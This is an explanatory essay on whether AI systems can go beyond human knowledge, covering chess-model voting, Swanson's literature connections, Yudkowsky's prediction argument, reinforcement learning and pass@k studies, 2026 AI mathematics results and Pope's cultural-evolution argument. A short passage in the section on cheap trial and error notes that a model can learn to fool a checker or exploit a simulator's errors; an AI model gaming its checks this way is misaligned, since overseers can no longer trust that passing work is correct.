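At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures make the most likely option even more likely. If three options have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 66 percent, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to more than 99 percent. On the question that 60 percent of people answered correctly, a model at a temperature near zero would be right every time.

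Picking the likeliest answer works like a vote among the sources. Suppose three judges are each right 60 percent of the time, and one judge's errors have nothing to do with another's. The majority is right if all three judges are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Its chance of being right is therefore:

0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If 11 judges are each right 60 percent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 judges, the figure rises to about 98 percent. But if the judges all learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same errors, their majority is right only 60 percent of the time, no more often than any one of them.

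Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

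At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Even at 1450, the usual rating formula predicts that this model would score about 93 percent of the points against a player rated 1000. The models beat the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts.

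Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so a vote among them removes many of these blunders. In games played by the weakest model, lowering the temperature improved the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points for an average move, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than its sources. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' moves were too alike. In common positions, its training games varied less than those in the other two sets. A vote among players can't supply an idea that all of them lack. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 is not like one rated 2000 who makes slips.

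A rating of 1500 is also not very high, since Lichess gives it to every new player. Zhang and colleagues claim only that averaging removes errors, and they say their result is not evidence that models can find solutions that human experts can't.

The model has to combine votes from similar positions, because after about 15 moves nearly every chess game reaches a position that nobody has played before. It can do this only if the training data contains enough similar cases. A fact that appears once in the corpus has only one source, so there is nothing to average.

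When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if most sources are wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a model on text by simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. Each of 100 experts knew only 20 percent of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 gave a variety of wrong ones. Real people's mistakes are less varied, because people copy them from each other.

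### Choosing the best source

A model can also do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly but only 10 percent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right half the time. If each of them wrote 80 percent of the text on their own subject and 20 percent of the text on the other's, an exact imitator would be right this often:

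0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

The model would beat both of them without a lower temperature. At a low temperature, it would always follow the specialist and be right 90 percent of the time.

Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact imitator of two experts, a and b, can beat both only if:

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

Here r is an expert's expected score on a question, g is the expert's share of the text on that question, and the average is over all questions. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for both kinds of question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote equally about both subjects, the product would be zero, and the imitator would be right only half the time.

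They also tested this with simulated experts who each knew as little as 1 percent of the facts. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the model answered nearly every question correctly. Since the experts' errors were random, some of this success may have come from voting.

How well real text meets the condition depends on the subject. Chemists write most of the available text about reaction mechanisms, but people with no medical training write a great deal about diets. The model also has to recognize from the prompt which kind of text to imitate. A question phrased like a post on a beginners' forum may get the kind of answer beginners give each other.

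A model that chooses well among its sources has far more breadth than any person, but on any one question it does no better than its best source. Until the 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium caused many ulcers. A model trained on the medical literature of 1975 would have given the wrong explanation at any sampling temperature, and following the specialists would not have helped, because they also believed that explanation.

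### Combining what different people know

An idea can follow from several documents together even if none of them contains it. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such ideas undiscovered public knowledge. In 1986 he published an example from medicine. Articles on fish oil reported that it makes blood flow more easily. Articles on Raynaud's phenomenon, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold, reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick. Researchers in the two fields did not draw on each other's work, and nobody had suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil until Swanson did.

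*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial of the idea. Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, and neither group knew who was taking which. Swanson quotes an earlier report of the trial, which concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold. The trial was small, but Swanson had found a plausible treatment by reading, much as a hunter could make a better bow by combining two communities' designs.

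Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to make connections of this kind. For example, one simulated expert might know which town an invented singer comes from, another might know who the mayor of that town is, and the model would be asked who is mayor of the singer's town. The model, which had a billion weights, had trained on up to 80,000 two-step facts of this form, but in each case a single expert had known both halves. It recalled the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 percent of the new questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple method that relied on which names and relations often occur together.

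Varying the wording of the separate facts in training raised the score to 37 percent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, raised it to more than 60 percent. Writing out the step splits a question that no expert could answer into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. Swanson's task was harder than this test because nobody had told him which two fields to connect.

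*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and models could tell real abstracts from altered ones. The researchers took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for instance by turning an increase into a decrease. The models' choice was the version with the lower perplexity (the less surprising text).

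Random guessing would average 50 percent. The 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4 percent, and those who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on an item averaged 66.2 percent. The 15 models averaged 81.4 percent. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones. Versions that developers had further trained for conversation did slightly worse than versions with pretraining alone, so reinforcement learning can't explain the models' advantage.

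Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. The models did no better on papers from early in the year, which were more likely to have circulated online before the models finished training. A small model trained only on neuroscience papers, with the test items excluded, also beat the experts. Scores fell sharply when the models saw only the altered sentences, so the models must have been using the rest of the abstract, such as the description of the method.

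This is good evidence that a model can use patterns across a literature too large for any person to read. Many of the studies are noisy and the model was trained on thousands of them, so the patterns may come as much from averaging results as from combining them. Luo and colleagues suspect that predictions in neuroscience depend on many weak signals spread across the field.

Different items were hard for the models and for the experts. Item difficulty had a correlation of 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and experts. Voting works best when errors differ, so models and experts should do better together than either does alone. A follow-up, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found that they did.

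Predicting a result is only part of making a discovery. In this test, a scientist had already chosen the question and designed the experiment, and the model only had to choose between two possible results. Luo and colleagues note that a result that a model predicts confidently might be a minor advance, while an important result might be one it rates as unlikely.

### Predicting text and writing it

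In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A person can write the line "8633 = 89 × 97" by multiplying 89 and 97, but a model predicting everything after the equals sign has to find the factors of 8633, which is much harder. With very large primes, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

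The results section of a scientific paper is a more useful example. The scientists who wrote it had seen the outcome of the experiment, but a model that reads the paper in order has to predict it from the description of the method. The neuroscience test had the same form, which may be why the models could outdo experts in the field. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument, using doctors' notes as the example.

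Yudkowsky also argues that predicting somebody's mistakes is different from being prone to them. An actor who knew a person well enough to guess their mistakes could play them convincingly without becoming any less capable. He concludes that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being a human, and that models that learned to do it would probably not think as people do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares pretraining with predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On this theory, the brain develops a model of the world because the model improves its predictions. If the theory is right, human intelligence comes partly from learning to predict. But people also learn by acting and seeing the results, so the comparison does not show how capable a system could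 become by learning to predict text alone.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss that a particular system will reach. A model could lower its loss by factoring large numbers, yet models don't learn to do this from lists of factors. Such lists are a tiny part of the corpus, so training lowers the loss far more by improving predictions of ordinary sentences. A model also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation it can do before each token. And some text, such as a report of last night's lottery numbers, can't be predicted from anything earlier in the text, so no amount of intelligence would reduce that part of the loss.

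Yudkowsky acknowledged that the models of the time could not factor large numbers and were still less intelligent than people in many ways. He and one of his defenders in the comments say his claim is about what training rewards. Prediction continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human ability, because a better mind could always predict some text better. This refutes the claim that a model must stop at the level of the people who wrote its training text. It can't show that any actual model has passed that level, so evidence for that has to come from tests.

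A model might also have learned more than its answers show. If a model trained on games by chess players of every level is given the opening of a game between two beginners, the best prediction of the next move may be a blunder. Predicting that blunder would lower the model's loss even if it could find a better move. Luo and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring the models' probabilities directly instead of asking them questions. They say that asking questions can give less reliable results.

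### Why models made so few discoveries

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" (Marginal Revolution, *Dwarkesh's Question*, 2025). Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice, for example, that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure in that. Swanson had made this kind of connection by hand.

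Carl, in *Is AI good for science*, paraphrases Amodei as answering that he wasn't sure, but that larger models would change this. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, had joked in 2023 that models had probably made such discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". By February 2025 he was less confident and reported that Patel had heard no good answers.

Part of the explanation may be how models store facts. Suppose a model has learned from articles on fish oil that the oil makes blood flow more easily. To answer a question about Raynaud's, the model has to work in the opposite direction, from thick blood to something that thins it, and the reversal curse may prevent this. Pretraining also does little to teach the model to connect the two fields, because no document in the corpus connects them, so the connection helps predict very little text.

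*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, points to two differences between models and human researchers. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from its own attempts. It also works only when given a task, whereas people's minds wander, and they may have an idea while thinking about something else. Gwern suggests imitating mind-wandering with a program that repeatedly picks two stored ideas at random and asks a model to look for a connection. Another model would judge the result, and the program would save the good connections to combine with others later.

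The difficulty is that a million ideas make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. Gwern guesses that the search might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, which few users would pay for an occasional insight. The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. If one pair in a million were valuable, and the judge wrongly approved 1 percent of the useless ones, it would approve about 10,000 useless ideas for every valuable one. Somebody would then have to test the approved ideas, which can take years if it requires a medical trial.

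Goedecke also suggests that developers may not have built the right software around the models, and says that few people had explored this. A reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site proposes that AI can connect two fields if a person chooses the fields. Patel came to think that language models lacked some fundamental capabilities. In a June 2025 essay quoted in New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025), he wrote that this made it hard to get ordinary human-like work out of them.

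By October 2026, OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematics papers written by one of its models, so the claim that models had discovered nothing was out of date, at least in that field. The evidence was weaker in medicine, where Patel had expected connections to be easy to find. The closest example was the eye drug that the AI system Robin proposed, but it had shown promise only in cells, and people had chosen which disease to target.

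These successes don't settle whether predicting human text would have been enough on its own. The systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, given time to reason before answering, or connected to software that let them search the literature and use experimental results. In 2024, one reader of Yudkowsky's post remarked that the question of what prediction alone could achieve had become academic, because developers were no longer building their best models that way.

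## Learning beyond the human record by trial and feedback

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for producing what works rather than for matching what somebody wrote. To improve a model's programming, for example, developers have it write several programs for the same task. They then run each program against a set of tests and train the model to make the successful ones more likely. Developers can do this even for programs they don't know how to write, as long as tests are available.

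A common method, called GRPO, uses this formula to decide how strongly to reinforce or discourage each attempt:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If one attempt in eight passes, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attempt then gets a value of about +2.6 and each failure gets −0.4, so a rare success changes the weights a lot. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing. It therefore has to start with problems it can already solve occasionally.

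### Go with and without human teachers

DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned from 30 million moves by expert Go players, according to the World Economic Forum (2017), then improved by playing against itself for several months. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules of Go and started by playing at random. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days and about 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a later version that had won all 60 of its online games against professionals.

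For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network produces a probability p for every legal move and a forecast v of who will win. A search program uses these to explore how the game might continue, which gives it a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides until somebody wins, and records the result as z. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

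The first term penalizes bad forecasts of the winner, and the last discourages very large weights. The middle term is almost the same as the pretraining loss, except that the network has to match the moves the search favored instead of the next word a person wrote. In effect, the network learns to imitate its own play with more computation. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

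*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a summary of DeepMind's paper, describes how a program trained without human games developed its play. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. After 19 hours, it used basic ideas such as territory and influence. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that humans had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer some variations of its own. A version first trained on human games learned faster but ended up weaker. In Go, at least, inherited culture saved time at the start but was unnecessary for reaching the highest level.

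AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. It could play that many because Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate a game perfectly with very little computation, and every game ends with a clear winner. The Greenland kayak makers had to test each change at sea, and the results could be mixed, since a keel that steadied the boat might also have slowed it down. The psychologist Gary Marcus also cautioned that AlphaGo's design might contain its programmers' knowledge of how to build machines for such games, which would mean that even AlphaGo Zero inherited some human knowledge.

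In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky points out that human civilization also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since there were no aliens to teach it. But many of civilization's trials were harvests, voyages and illnesses, which take much longer than a simulated game.

### The era of experience

David Silver, one of AlphaGo's main developers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think the same approach can work far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. New theorems and technologies are not in that data anyway. Silver and Sutton expect future AI systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of single conversations.

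One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more while working with software that checks proofs. People therefore wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs, but the system still depended on human work because people had also invented the formal language and the checking software.

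Silver and Sutton also distinguish rewards based on human predictions from rewards based on results. An expert who reads a cake recipe can guess whether the cake will be good, but a model that learns from such guesses cannot discover a recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes. If somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward comes from the result, and Silver and Sutton call it grounded. Their many other examples include exam results, energy use and the strength of a material. They write that without this grounding, an AI would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

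Silver and Sutton explain convincingly why judging by results can take a system beyond its teachers, but they are less convincing about how soon that could happen in most fields. One of their examples is a scientific AI whose reward depends on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. That amount changes slowly and for many reasons, so it would be very hard for the system to tell which of its actions had helped. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems did not move from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended real-world problems. They expect AI systems to do so once they can act in the real world over long periods and learn from rewards based on what happens there.

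### Whether training adds ability or brings it out

Language models differ from AlphaGo Zero because they begin reinforcement learning with everything they learned from human text. Researchers disagree about whether the training gives them new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success, independent of the others, then:

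chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can make a model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. For example, a model that solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 5 percent. Its pass@256, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, is almost 100 percent. If after training it solves the first problem in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but its pass@256 falls to about 50 percent.

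Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They tested open models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. These are their results for a model with 7 billion weights on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
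|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given many attempts at 30 hard competition problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the original model's result. In another test, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest solvable problems and found that it had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25.

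They conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions already within their range. They attribute this to a language model having far more possible moves than a Go program. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely enough to earn rewards, but it also keeps the model from trying anything very different, because most unusual strings of text are nonsense. Training on reasoning written by a stronger model did extend what a smaller model could solve. In the terms of cultural evolution, models gained new abilities through social learning but not through individual learning.

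The effect varied with the method and length of training. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods on the same 821 problems, and three left the model's score at 256 attempts slightly higher than before. The score fell more when they trained the model longer with one method. They left open whether training on a much larger scale would let a model surpass its starting version.

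Later work has not settled the matter. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the opposing view that models can find new kinds of solution if they train for long enough on unfamiliar tasks. *ProRL* (2025), which argues for this view, used prolonged training. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the reported gains from this approach were largest where the starting model was weak.

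*AuXSpec* provides some of the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add to a model's abilities. It trained a model with 27 billion parameters to turn descriptions of programs into precise specifications that a computer can check. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7 percent of the test problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3 percent after it. It solved 33 problems only after the training and one only before. But the gap narrowed from 13 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier version might have solved some of the remaining problems with more attempts.

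*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the opposite for a different, 14-billion-weight model. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. The tasks, models and training all differed, so both results could be right.

Part of the disagreement is about which solutions count as within a model's range. A model gives some probability, however small, to every possible text, so in principle every solution is within range. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It will get all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8⁵⁰), so a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly find no correct solution. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 98 percent, it will solve the whole problem 36 percent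 of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a view of this kind, that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until a model can combine them.

A model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from. One remedy is a curriculum, which moves from easier problems to harder ones as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

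Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning is limited to what the pretrained model could already produce, that can include proofs that appear nowhere in its training corpus. If the model writes such a proof once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning can make the proof common, or a checker can pick it out. The best test of whether AI goes beyond the human record is therefore to give it problems that nobody has solved.

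### Unsolved problems in mathematics

AI systems solved several such problems in 2026. In May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it.

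Announcements like these do not show how often AI succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, and outsiders can't tell how much help the model had from mathematicians. It may also be unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

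To get a fairer measure, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures from Erdős's unsolved problems and gave five AI systems one attempt at each. An attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours. The systems had no human help and no internet connection, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none.

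The systems had to write each proof in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. The checker also guards against cheating, for example by rejecting a proof that assumes its conclusion or proves a slightly different statement. A proof that passes is therefore very reliable, but the requirement may hide other successes, since a system might find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean. Some arguments also rely on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library.

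A score of 3 percent is more impressive than it sounds, because Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from 652 that were still open. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a leading journal. AI users had been working through the website for months, so some of the easier problems had already been solved. Bloom had earlier criticized using the whole website as a test, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He regards a few of AI's other results, including the one on the unit distance conjecture, as a turning point.

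A problem can also be listed as open when it has already been solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, discusses a project in which an AI system examined 700 Erdős conjectures that the website listed as open, and experts checked its most promising answers. The project reported 13 successes, but in some of them the AI had found a solution already in the literature. Finding such solutions is useful to mathematicians, who had lost track of them, but it is retrieval of inherited knowledge. The survey warns against treating 13 in 700 as the rate at which AI can prove new results.

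On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, including a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the results without them could contain errors. Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new.

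Checking the 722 manuscripts by hand would take about 1,400 to 2,200 reviews if two or three experts read each one. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions at that rate. Formal proofs greatly reduce the work of finding mistakes, but software cannot yet reliably judge which theorems matter.

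Establishing that a proof is correct also doesn't show how original it is. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to distinguish such a change from a new idea. This is true of human work too. A proof that combines old techniques in a new way still adds to what civilization knows, as Swanson's idea about fish oil did.

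### Research without a proof checker

AI systems have had less clear success on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

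Two cases are too few to show how often AI research fails, and companies have since released stronger models. The original authors might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the result fits the difference in feedback. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs, and models have trained on that signal many times. It is harder to score whether an experiment answers the question or was worth doing.

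In September 2026, a dispute over an enzyme showed how hard it can be to separate new knowledge from inherited knowledge. Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

These accounts can both be true, because a model might have added an important step to what the group already knew. If the group's findings were in the model's prompt, a result might have come from people even if it appears nowhere in the training corpus. An outsider would need the group's earlier results and the full exchange between the researchers and the model to find out what Claude contributed. Repeating the work without the group's findings would also help. These checks are unnecessary for a Go program that has never seen a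 human game.

### Where trial and error is cheap

Games, formal mathematics and much of programming allow fast and fairly reliable checks. The search for better algorithms does too, even when nobody knows the best possible answer. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FrontierCS, a collection of more than 100 such problems in computer science, in which software scores any proposed solution from 0 to 100. AI has gone furthest beyond the human record in these fields, where a model can learn from millions of its own attempts.

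But a check that is easy to run can still be wrong. A program may pass every test and fail on a case the tests left out. In July 2026 the organizers of another set of unsolved mathematics problems removed two because their checking software might have missed correct solutions. Reinforcement learning makes such mistakes more serious, because a model that finds a way to fool the checker gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

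Engineering and chemistry lie in between. A simulator can test thousands of designs for a wing or a molecule overnight, but it includes only the effects that its makers understood and had the computing power to calculate. A model that trains on the simulator may learn to exploit its errors, so somebody still has to build and test the best designs. Automated laboratories speed this up for experiments that robots can repeat, such as mixing small amounts of liquid.

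Feedback is much slower in medicine, farming and public policy. A farmer in a cool climate may get one harvest a year, and a trial of a drug to prevent dementia can take many years. Faster thinking by an AI can improve the choice of experiment, but researchers must still wait for crops to grow and patients to age. In law, teaching and the arts, the results depend largely on how people respond, and people often disagree about what counts as success.

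A model that practises reasoning on mathematics may also reason better about medicine and so need fewer experiments, though it would still need some. In 1975, for example, a model might have guessed that bacteria caused stomach ulcers, but somebody would have had to treat patients and wait to see whether the ulcers came back.

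## Whether AI systems can build up knowledge of their own

People need culture because each person starts life knowing nothing, and most of what they learn is lost when they die. A language model starts with much of what people have written, and its weights last as long as somebody keeps a copy. An AI might therefore go beyond the human record just by continuing to learn, without any culture of its own, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

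### One large mind or many small ones

Learning from people can take an AI only about as far as people have got. It may do better than any one of its sources by combining them, but someone or something still has to discover what nobody knows yet, and copying doesn't reduce the effort that first discovery takes. Copying can change whether it takes less effort for one mind to discover a lot or for many minds to discover a little each.

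For animals, this depends on how quickly the cost of a brain rises with its size. Large brains need a lot of food and make birth dangerous. In a mathematical model of how human brains evolved, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues assumed that the cost rises with the square of the size. Suppose that each unit of brain can discover one unit of knowledge, and that a brain of one unit costs K. A single brain that discovers N units then costs:

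K × N²

If N separate brains discover one unit each, they cost only KN in total, but they also have to learn what the others found. If that takes one more unit of brain, each brain costs K × 2² = 4K, and the whole group costs:

4K × N

For 100 units of knowledge, the single brain costs 10,000K and the group costs 400K, so social learning is a bargain.

The result changes if the resources a brain needs rise only in proportion to its size. The single brain then needs 100K, while the group needs 200K, because every member needs extra resources for the ability to copy. The memory and computing needed to run an AI model grow roughly in proportion to its number of weights, and a model doesn't have to teach a successor before it dies. By this argument, an AI that already had our culture would do best to focus on individual learning.

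The calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that one extra unit of brain can hold everything the others discover, but knowledge takes up space no matter who discovered it. People get around this partly by specializing. The cost of training an AI also rises faster than its size. Pretraining arithmetic is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and developers usually increase both. So a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, costs about four times as much, which looks more like the animal case.

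Even so, the best known way to get ability from a fixed amount of computing is to train one big model rather than many small ones, as the AI researcher Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A large model may gain from having chemistry, law and programming in the same weights. The calculation ignores this possible gain because it treats units of knowledge as separate.

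One mind making 100 discoveries in a row takes far longer than 100 minds making one each at the same time. Developers already avoid this delay in training by running copies of a model on thousands of processors, each with different text, and combining the resulting changes into one set of weights. A company could similarly have thousands of copies try things and then pool what they learned. It hardly matters whether we call the copies one mind or a society, as long as what each one learns reaches the others.

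### What people gained when knowledge outlived them

In his essay, Pope argues that human history gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden leap in AI ability like the one people made when culture began to develop rapidly. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and the genes they pass on change only slightly in each generation. People began to pass on some of what they had learned as well as their genes.

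He estimates the gain by assuming that a brain makes two small changes, or updates, every second for 20 years:

2 × 31.5 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Suppose that only one in 10,000 of these reaches the next generation through culture:

1.26 billion / 10,000 ≈ 126,000

Genetic evolution makes one update per generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster. His inputs are guesses, and he treats an update in one brain as equal to a change in a whole species' genes, though he thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. Still, culture would be over 100 times faster even if people passed on only one update in 10 million. The estimate therefore gives good reason to think that culture advanced much faster than genes, though the 100,000 figure is unreliable.

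Pope argues that AI developers have no such gain in reserve. Evolution spent billions of steps of learning in each animal and threw the results away, whereas developers put most of their computing into training and keep the trained model. They do usually start each new model from random weights, which wastes the computing they spent on the old one. But each leading model uses far more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used this fraction of the new model's computing:

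1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

Recovering all of it would add only 11 percent.

It is less certain that Pope has explained the human leap. Animals passed on learned behaviour long before people did. Young animals learn from their parents, beavers inherit dams, and monkeys have "mirror" neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another animal do so. If any species could have gained a factor of 100,000 by passing on more of its learning, it is odd that none did for so long. One answer is that only language can carry general knowledge about the world. But in that case, the leap may have come from a particular invention, and AI systems could be one invention away from a leap of their own, which we could not tell in advance by comparing amounts of computing.

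*Continuing the takeoffs debate* offers another way in which gradual change could have had an abrupt effect. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill disappears at the first failure, a chain of copying lasts on average for this many learners:

1 / (1 − p)

A tradition copied with 90 percent accuracy lasts for an average of 10 learners, and with 95 percent accuracy it lasts for 20. As a species slowly gets better at copying, its traditions suddenly last much longer, which gives its members more chances to improve them.

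*Continuing the takeoffs debate* also examines an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that supports Pope's conclusion. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for accumulating culture, so a small change in that direction could have a huge effect once it happened. But developers constantly select AI systems for usefulness, so they should pick up such changes gradually. The essay replies that researchers overlook things too. For years, AI researchers neglected neural networks, the kind of program that language models use, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*.

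Memory may be an oversight of this kind. Pope's comparison covers what a model learns in training, but a model also works things out while people use it. If someone explains a new idea to a chatbot, the chatbot won't remember it in a new conversation unless software has saved it, whereas a colleague would remember it the next day. A model with fixed weights is more like Pope's animals than his humans, since one copy can solve a hard problem in a conversation without passing anything on to the other copies. Much of what happens in conversations is routine, so nobody knows how much knowledge is lost this way.

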